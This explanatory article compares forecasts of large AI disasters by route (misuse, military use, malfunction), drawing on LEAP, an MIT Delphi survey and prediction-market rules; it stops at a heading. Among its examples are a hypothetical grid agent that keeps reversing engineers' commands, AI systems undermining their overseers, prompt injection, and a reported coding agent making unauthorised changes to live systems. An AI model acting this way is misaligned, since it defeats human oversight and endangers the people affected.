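# Forecasting large AI disasters: human misuse, military use and AI malfunction as separate routes

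## What do misuse, military use and malfunction mean in forecasts of AI disasters?

A forecast of an AI disaster is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause an event that kills many people or does billions of dollars of damage. Researchers collect these estimates from expert panels, people with a good record of prediction, and websites where anyone can enter a probability. AI could lead to a disaster by several routes. Someone could use it to do harm, armed forces could use it in war, or an AI system could do something nobody wanted. A forecaster can give one probability for all the routes together or a separate one for each.

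Three invented cases, with 200 deaths in each, show how the routes differ.

*Misuse* means that a person or group outside lawful military command deliberately uses AI to do harm, and the system does roughly what they want. For example, a criminal might direct AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) to lock a hospital chain's computers for ransom. If patient records and monitoring systems go down and 200 patients die as a result, this is misuse even if the criminal didn't want anyone to die, because the agents crippled the hospitals as the criminal intended.

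*Military use* covers every case in which armed forces use AI in weapons, targeting, command or cyber operations, whether or not they intend the resulting harm. For example, an air force might fire a missile at a block of flats that its AI targeting software has marked as an arms depot, killing 200 residents. The strike would count as military use even though the software made a mistake and no officer meant to hit a block of flats.

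*Malfunction* means that an AI system's own output or action causes harm that neither its operator nor its user intended. Suppose an AI agent managing a regional power grid misreads sensor data one January night, treats the lines as overloaded and shuts the grid down, and 200 people die in the cold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy management among the settings where unreliable agents matter most, because an agent can act before any person can step in.

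Suppose the engineers notice the mistake within minutes but cannot restore the power because the agent keeps reversing their commands. This is *loss of control*, a kind of malfunction in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so a grid agent that the engineers stopped after a day would not qualify. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions to AI.

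The blackout could also happen without any system malfunctioning. Five power companies compete on price, and each has replaced its night staff with an agent. When the voltage dips, every agent disconnects its own plant to protect it, as its designers intended. All five plants disconnect at once, and the region loses power. This is *structural risk*, harm that arises from incentives, competition or the wider setting rather than from a single bad actor or fault. Participants in a Singapore government conference on AI made much the same distinction in SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, which lists harm at the systemic level, for which no party is responsible or accountable, alongside harm by accident, by intent and by "willful indifference". The indifferent operator, who knows that the grid agent is unreliable and runs it anyway, is hard to class as either misuse or malfunction.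 So is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a website or database and an agent that reads them acts against its own user.

### Why the standard categories have no place for military use

The *International AI Safety Report* provides the closest thing the field has to a standard classification. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warn that these categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and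 include risks to the labour market and human autonomy.

Two of these categories fit the routes fairly well. Malfunctions match almost exactly. Malicious use mostly matches misuse, but the discussion of cyberattacks includes attackers with links to states, and a hacking unit under military command would belong to military use. Systemic risk corresponds only loosely to structural risk. The term can also mislead, because the European Union's AI Act uses it differently, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

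Military use has had no heading of its own since the series began. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treated lethal autonomous weapons and similar topics as out of scope because they were "covered in other fora". The UN General Assembly set the same limit in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and restricted it to the non-military domain. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) therefore left out military applications and autonomous weapons. It also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military, so whether a pathogen falls within the panel's scope depends on who makes it.

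Diplomats discuss military AI in separate forums. In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Governments have also talked for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The scientific reviews lack a heading for military use because of this division of labour, not because they found the military risk to be small. But a forecaster who takes the list of possible causes from those reviews will leave out the missile strike, even though its 200 deaths would count in any question about AI deaths from all causes.

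### Deaths, dollars and single events

Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI will cause "a catastrophe" may only be using the word differently. If they define it by a number of deaths or dollars, a third person can check the outcome. A high threshold also excludes the many small incidents that would otherwise make the answer a certain Yes. But these definitions leave out harms that nobody has an agreed way to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, treats that collapse as intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. It gives such harm as an example of catastrophic harm, alongside more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage.

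Thresholds vary widely, and so does the ratio of damage to deaths. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, set the threshold in *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* at 100 deaths and/or 1 billion dollars of damage, which is 10 million dollars per death. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, used 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars, which is 2 billion dollars per death. The MIT figures give a ratio of 100,000 dollars per death.

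The ratio of deaths to damage in a threshold can change the share of the total that a forecaster gives to misuse, even if their beliefs about the world stay the same. A cyberattack may do enormous damage and kill hardly anyone, while a missile strike may kill dozens and destroy one cheap building. A strike that kills 60 people meets the institute's threshold, but a cyberattack that costs 60 billion dollars does not. On Metaculus' scale, the cyberattack would be 60 times the threshold and the strike would fall short.

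Harm can also pass a threshold without any event that people would recognise as a disaster. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one panelist in the MIT study, who pointed out that if AI puts 200 graphic designers earning 50,000 dollars a year out of work for a year, the damage exceeds 1 million dollars. For 20,000 designers, the lost income would be 1 billion dollars. Losses from fraud add up in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute cites the nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025, which is a total for the year rather than the loss from a single attack.

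Forecasting questions differ on whether harm can add up over time. On Manifold, a prediction market where users trade on the answers to questions, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts only a single event and converts each death into $10 million of damage. Another Manifold question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, sets a limit of three days and requires AI to be the primary cause. The creator of a third question ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can add up over the years until they reach 1,000, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The choice affects some routes more than others, because a missile strike or a grid failure happens on a particular day, whereas fraud and road deaths accumulate steadily.

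### The vocabulary of forecasting

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question resolves as Yes or No. Metaculus wants them specific enough that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count. It advises authors in *Question writing* to consider how the rules would apply if something unexpected happened, and in its *Question checklist* to check whether the headline claims more or less than the rules do. Readers of forecasts often see only the headline. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the criteria for Metaculus' malfunction questions require unexpected behavior by an AI system and exclude cases involving human orders or negligence. The hospital attack would not meet these criteria, and the grid shutdown would meet them only if the operator had been watching the agent properly.

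A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If a region has had three deadly blackouts in 30 years, the base rate is 10% a year. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Which record forecasters use depends on the route: past cyberattacks for the hospitals, past targeting errors for the missile and past blackouts for the grid. The method is less reliable for new technology, because the record may contain nothing similar. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

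A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. Metaculus' announcement *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* describes a format in which forecasters answer a child question twice, once assuming the answer to a parent question is Yes and once assuming it is No. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI catastrophes the same way, first assuming slow progress in AI and then rapid progress. To get an overall probability, each conditional forecast is weighted by the probability of its branch, and the results are added. With invented numbers, if rapid progress has a 30% chance, and a disaster has a 20% chance under rapid progress and 5% otherwise, the overall chance of a disaster is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

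A *scoring rule* turns a probability forecast into a score once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, which *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

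The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. In its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus rejects a simpler rule, which awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome, because it is not "proper". Under that rule, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability *p* can expect 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) points. This sum is largest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster can expect more points by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.7.

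Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge even with a proper scoring rule. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 5% get nearly the same score (0.0001 and 0.0025), although the second thought a disaster five times as likely. It takes many questions to tell which of them has better judgement.

A *superforecaster* is a generalist who has proven accurate on short-range questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament of more than 200 questions held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants. They typically stayed in that group from one year to the next, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* takes as proof that their success was not mostly luck. A forum post, *Is there an intuitive way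 to explain how much better*, says the Brier scores of their pooled forecasts were 60 to 70% lower than those of ordinary participants. The same post describes the questions as short- and medium-term and mostly geopolitical. Skill at such questions may carry over to forecasting AI disasters decades away, but the tournament did not test this.

### What a split could improve

Forecasters could test whether splitting a forecast by route makes it more accurate. One group would state a single probability for a large AI disaster, and another would estimate misuse, military use and malfunction separately, then combine the results. Splitting improves accuracy if the second group's combined forecasts earn lower Brier scores over many questions. Consulting a separate record for each route might help that group, but overlooking a route that isn't on the list would make its forecasts less accurate.

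Splitting a forecast by route could make it more useful because different people can act on different routes. A hospital's security chief can do something about the criminal's agents but not about the missile. A grid regulator and a defence ministry can each act on routes that the other can't. Some laws and insurance policies also treat the cases differently. A separate figure for their own route could help these people even if the total were no more accurate, as long as that figure is reasonably accurate.

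## How likely do expert panels think a large AI disaster is, and by which route?

Two expert panels reported in 2026 on how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave one probability for all causes together and ranked the likely causes without giving a probability for each. A panel assembled by MIT researchers gave a probability for each of 24 risks but no total. Neither panel divided the risks into misuse, military use and malfunction, so comparing these routes requires sorting the panels' answers first.

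### LEAP's forecast for 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel that answers a new set of questions in each "wave". The second wave, in August and September 2025, surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Wave 9 also surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

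In Wave 9, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The hospital attack, the missile strike and the grid shutdown, with 200 deaths each, would all meet the death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

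It is hard to say whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. But those questions resolved within three years, while the AI disaster question runs to 2050.

LEAP also asked when the event would happen, assuming it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the chance that the event happens at all gives a rough forecast for those dates.

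| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | about 18% | 35% | 70% |

The first two columns are only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2035, if it comes, at 20%, 50% and 60%. The medians are 62% and 50%, as in LEAP, and their product is 31%. But the result depends on which expert gave which answers:

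- If the expert at 30% answered 50% on timing, the one at 62% answered 20% and the one at 90% answered 60%, their forecasts for 2035 are 15%, 12% and 54%. The median is 15%.
- If the expert at 30% answered 20%, the one at 62% answered 60% and the one at 90% answered 50%, the forecasts are 6%, 37% and 45%. The median is 37%.

The institute also words the condition as the event occurring, with no end date. If some forecasters also considered events after 2050, the figures for 2031 and 2035 should be a little higher.

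The experts' figures look much like a constant risk of 4% a year from mid-2026, which would add up to about 20% by the end of 2031, 32% by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050. Half of the probability falls before 2036, but the medians don't imply that the yearly risk rises much after that. Perhaps the experts expect safeguards to improve as AI grows more capable, which could keep the yearly risk from rising. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

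### Which causes LEAP's forecasters expected

Forecasters most often expected a large AI disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are malfunctions, while cyberattacks and weaponization are misuse unless armed forces carry them out. Malfunction and misuse therefore each have one cause at the top of the ranking and one at the bottom, with military use in between. Military use ranks fairly high, although the *International AI Safety Report* gives it no heading of its own.

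The order of the routes doesn't show how to divide the 62% among them. It reflects how commonly forecasters expected each cause, and they can name one cause far more often than another while thinking it only slightly more likely. If 80 out of 100 forecasters thought infrastructure errors just one or two percentage points likelier than military systems, a count of first choices would still put infrastructure errors far ahead.

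The order also depends on the threshold. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, but transport accidents would presumably not make the list if the threshold were 1 million deaths.

### LEAP's forecast of a global catastrophe

LEAP asked separately about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. Forecasters answered under two scenarios, one with slow progress, where AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI.

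| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but it depends on an estimate of 0.08%, and few forecasters can have had much reason to choose that over, say, 0.2%. The experts put the chance of an event with 50 deaths by 2050 at 62%, about twelve times the 5% they gave for a global catastrophe under rapid progress. The 62% does not assume rapid progress, so the gap under rapid progress is probably wider.

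*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LEAP's slow-progress scenario already includes advances that people dispute, such as a general household robot. If that is right, a world with less progress than the scenario assumes could have a lower risk than the figures in the first row.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller events to serve as warnings that led to protective rules before then. On that view, an event with 50 deaths might make the global catastrophe less likely, and a forecaster could, without contradiction, think such an event probable and the catastrophe very unlikely.

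Forecasters also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share among experts was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. This disagreement is partly about what counts as an AI disaster. If a government uses AI to help plan a nuclear war, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons, even if they agree on everything that happened.

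### The MIT panel's method

In the MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts rated many risks one at a time. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their initial ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in two further rounds in October and November. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

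Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks was claimed by 84 experts, while 125 said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals. The figures for misuse and malfunction therefore come from partly different groups of experts.

For each risk, the survey asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years, and experts spread 100 points across the levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, sets out the scale. In deaths and money, the top three levels are:

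- *Substantial*: 1 to 99 casualties, or 1 million to 100 million dollars of financial loss.
- *Severe*: mass casualties with up to 1 million deaths, or 100 million to 10 billion dollars of loss.
- *Catastrophic*: more than 1 million deaths, or at least 100 billion dollars of loss.

The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds at once, experts were to use the highest level that applied. So an expert might put 20 points on catastrophe from AI-enabled cyberattacks while thinking of financial losses, not deaths.

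MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* reports both an average severity and the chance of a catastrophe. In its example of the average, an expert assigns a 20% probability to severity level 1, 30% to level 2, 30% to level 3, 15% to level 4 and 5% to level 5. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25) gives an average severity of 2.55.

Two risks can have the same average score but different chances of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race among AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems) both scored 3.49 out of 5, but experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the better figure for comparing routes to disaster.

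### Misuse and malfunction in the MIT figures

Experts answered under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the main results by route, as the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Closest route | Business as usual | With mitigations |
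|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Any | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse and military use | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Structural risk | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Malfunction | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Malfunction | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The closest match for the grid shutdown is the category "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to work reliably. It did not rank among the five most severe risks. Experts put its chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10% with mitigations, similar to the 9% for AI pursuing its own goals.

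Misuse looks more likely than malfunction if one compares weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, with AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%. This lead is uncertain because Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, which includes 17%. The category also includes autonomous weapons, and they acknowledge that it ranges from national weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. Excluding the state programmes would lower the figure for misuse, perhaps to no more than the figure for malfunction.

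Adding up the study's categories for each route would not show how likely that route is, because a single disaster could fall under two or three categories and experts did not estimate how often that would happen. The study has separate categories for fraud and disinformation, which are forms of misuse, and for failures among several interacting AI systems, which can be malfunctions. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, partly because catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

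The overlap is clearest for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers AI systems with skills that could do mass harm, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. The harm could come from a malicious person, a system with its own goals or a technical failure. A biological weapon made with AI's help plausibly belongs both here and under weapons and cyberattacks. The 21.5% is better understood as a forecast about a condition that increases the danger from several routes than as a forecast for one route.

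Mitigations lowered the estimated risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points, or 43%, and the estimated risk from AI pursuing its own goals by 8 points, or about 47%. The survey described the mitigations only in general terms, so an expert on cyberattacks may have pictured better network security while an expert on AI goals pictured better testing before release. The similar reductions therefore don't mean that the same measures would work for both.

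All 272 experts also chose up to three risks from the whole list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, ahead of power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Since everyone chose from the same list, the result doesn't depend on which specialists rated which risk. However, it measures concern, which can differ from probability. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in concern but twentieth in severity.

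### How far to trust the MIT probabilities

The MIT percentages are means, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above most of the others. If five experts gave 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 75%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, and that they disagreed more about AI goals and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The mean of 17% for AI pursuing its own goals could therefore combine many low forecasts with some very high ones.

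The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up as well. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and each rated the dangers closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But in LEAP's question about 50 deaths, the superforecasters gave the higher figure, perhaps because they did not regard an event of that size as extreme.

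These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the comparison between routes. If every expert doubled the true risk of each route, the ratio between the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from AI pursuing its own goals would stay the same. But the bias may well differ between groups, because people who study loss of control and people who study cyberattacks may not exaggerate equally.

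### An older survey of scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a more direct question about routes in their 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The 75 respondents then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

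- A single superintelligent system takes control.
- Many AI systems seek influence until people can no longer stop them.
- Society pursues goals that are easy to measure and gradually loses control of its future.
- AI contributes to a devastating war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median for every scenario fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These figures add up to at most 82.5%, which is possible because medians need not sum to 100%.

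In the respondents' answers, misuse looks about as likely as malfunction only if the scenarios are compared one by one. Grouping them by route would give malfunction a larger share, because the first two scenarios describe malfunction and the third resembles passive loss of control, while misuse and war have one scenario each. The high figure for "other" suggests that respondents did not think the five scenarios covered everything. A list of three routes could have the same problem if it had no place for structural risk.

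Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasts for AI as a whole. The tournament's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with about 800 million deaths by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues.

### What the panels agree on

None of these surveys shows one route far ahead of the others. LEAP's forecasters put a malfunction and a form of misuse together at the top, the gap between misuse and malfunction in the MIT survey is within the margin of error, and the medians in the 2021 survey are nearly equal. Cyberattacks rank high in both 2026 studies. A forecast that covered only misuse or only malfunction would leave out much of what these experts expect.

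The 2026 panels seem to disagree about weapons. LEAP's panel ranks deliberate weaponization near the bottom, while the MIT panel ranks weapons and cyberattacks near the top. Much of this difference may be due to the categories and thresholds. The MIT category includes cyberattacks, which LEAP counts separately, and weapons such as engineered pathogens matter more when the threshold is 1 million deaths than when it is 50.

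| Survey | Event | Period | Average used | Place of military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To 2050 | Median | A separate cause |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | Death of more than 10% of people | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Median | Part of AI risk as a whole |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | To 2030 | Mean | Within weapons and cyberattacks |
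| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Existential catastrophe, assumed to have happened | None | Median | A war scenario |

Because the definitions differ so much, the percentages can conflict. The MIT experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's medians imply a lower chance, about 16%, for all causes together by 2031, even though the MIT threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. The financial thresholds are the same, so a cyberattack that did $150 billion of damage would count in both studies. A missile strike that killed 200 people would count only in LEAP, because of its lower threshold for deaths.

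Political harm also makes the MIT and LEAP results harder to compare. On the MIT scale, "authoritarian lock-in" is as catastrophic as 1 million deaths. LEAP covers authoritarianism in a separate question, in which the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP's 62% excludes this risk unless the same events also kill 50 people or cause enough damage to qualify.

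Military use is the hardest route to compare, because forecasters may not agree on whether a war counts as an AI disaster. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published its members' estimates and comments. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of 1 million deaths from AI at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. The overall chance is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The 70% estimate assumed that "AI-powered wars count" alongside misuse and takeover by AI. In a comment on the risk of war, a forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI estimate.

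## How do the rules of a forecasting question decide which disasters count?

Metaculus has two questions about a malfunction causing a disaster before 2032, and they differ only in how large the disaster must be. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the other requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

Both questions require unexpected behaviour by an AI system. They exclude behaviour that humans ordered, which removes misuse from the forecast. They also exclude cases of negligence, such as poor monitoring. This removes some disasters that most people would call malfunctions, because an agent that does great damage may well have had too much access or too little supervision.

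According to *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), Amazon's coding agent made unauthorised changes to live systems, and at least two outages of Amazon's cloud service followed, one lasting 13 hours. The source is an AI incident monitor with machine-written summaries, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Amazon blamed user error. If a similar outage cost $1 billion, then under the negligence rule the answer to the Metaculus question could depend on whether the person resolving it accepted Amazon's explanation.

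An early draft of the $1 billion question, posted in the LessWrong thread *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, covered any event "precipitated by AI" and did not mention malfunction. One commenter brought up the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and wanted the question to separate an AI that proves untrustworthy from one that performs reasonably well in a badly planned role. The published question has "malfunction" in its title.

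Metaculus users have asked about misuse separately. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) covered disasters widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) covered attacks that rely on language models in some important way, with the same deadline. Both questions resolved No.

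### The chance of a disaster between the two thresholds

Metaculus figures show that the community forecast for the $1 billion question was the same in October 2025 as at the start of the year, while the forecast for the $200 billion question rose.

| Malfunction before 2032 | December 2024 to January 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% (136 forecasters) | 80% (141 forecasters) |
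| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 25% (37 forecasters) | 40% (41 forecasters) |

Any malfunction that meets the higher thresholds also meets the lower ones, so the 80% chance for the lower thresholds includes the 40% chance for the higher ones. Subtracting leaves a 40% chance that at least one malfunction meets the lower thresholds but none meets the higher ones. The chance of a malfunction between the two sets of thresholds could be higher than that, because a larger one could happen too. For example, if one malfunction did $5 billion of damage in 2028 and another did $300 billion in 2030, both questions would resolve Yes, so the subtraction would leave out this case even though it includes an intermediate disaster.

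The same subtraction gave 55% at the start of 2025. Forecasters seem to have moved 15 points from intermediate disasters to very large ones, but the evidence is weak. Only 41 people had answered the $200 billion question by October, and the middle half of the earlier answers ranged from 8% to 60%. At least 100 of the people who answered the $1 billion question had not answered the $200 billion one, so the two forecasts also come from different groups.

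People who quote these forecasts can easily leave out the restriction to AI malfunction. In October 2024, a Samotsvety forecaster estimating the danger from AI in general cited Metaculus' 25% as the chance of "1k deaths or $200b damage by 2032". Someone who read only that comment would think the figure included cyberattacks and war.

### Orders, neglect and blame

Oleg Eterevsky created the Manifold market on whether AI will cause an incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths. It has the same stated thresholds as the Metaculus question but counts each death as $10 million of damage. An accident that killed 60 people and did $400 million of damage would therefore reach $1 billion on Manifold but miss both thresholds on Metaculus.

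Eterevsky also treats human involvement differently. A disaster counts if someone tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI. Help with research alone is not enough. A terrorist's bomb would count if ChatGPT had invented a new and much more powerful type, but not if the terrorist could have built it from a manual. When one trader asked about staff who fail to check on an AI although their contract requires it, Eterevsky called that "a clear YES", whereas Metaculus' rules would exclude it as negligence.

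Another Manifold market, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, also counts damage whether or not anyone was negligent. Company insiders need only have started the agent on purpose without intending the damage.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions. Within three days, a user called theshortbread copied the question on deaths and damage to Manifold with its full rules. To decide whether AI is the "primary cause" of a disaster, Carlini suggests asking who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. If an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviews and approves the design, the engineer is at fault rather than the AI.

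The answer in both cases could be the opposite under Metaculus' rules. Building a bridge from an unreviewed design looks like negligence, so its collapse would probably not count. If the engineer reviewed the design carefully but missed the AI's mistake, nobody was negligent, so the collapse probably would count.

The rule about fault may also explain a pattern in the answers that puzzled Carlini (2025). Most readers gave damage figures above a few billion dollars, yet most doubted that AI would greatly improve the ability of non-experts to cause harm. Carlini guessed that these readers expected experts to do the damage with AI. But under that rule the damage would usually not count, because the expert would be at fault. The readers may instead have expected AI systems to fail. Many of those who gave low figures argued that nobody would connect AI directly to large critical infrastructure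 in less than six years, which suggests that they too were thinking about malfunction.

The Manifold market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, created by the user cc6, is based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of loss of life, which covers both use and misuse of technology. Deaths involving weapons, transport, healthcare or infrastructure can all count, even if people share the responsibility. However, an official body or a major news organisation must report that AI was a primary cause. If investigators never publish their findings, or a government keeps them secret, the market could resolve No even though AI caused the disaster.

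Some questions have rules that cover more events than their titles suggest. The user waterlilly created Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, about damage of more than $100 million in 2026. Its rules, which an AI wrote, exclude human misuse and systems that operate as designed. But any behaviour the developers did not intend counts as loss of control, even if operators can stop it within minutes. One trader found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident in which the AI could not also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. That trader evidently had a far more dramatic event in mind than the rules require. The price was 25% in May 2026.

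Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". A global catastrophe here means a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. Despite the headline, the rules cover any such catastrophe that results mainly from deploying AI systems, so a war between autonomous weapons might qualify even if every weapon worked as intended.

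When 384 forecasters had answered, the community prediction was 30%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to about 67%. By June 2026, Metaculus had 468 forecasters on the question and the prediction was 25%. The forecast assumes that a global catastrophe happens, so it measures AI's share of the risk rather than the total risk. If the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause were 20%, a 25% share would put the chance of one caused by AI at 5%.

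### Six disasters under four sets of rules

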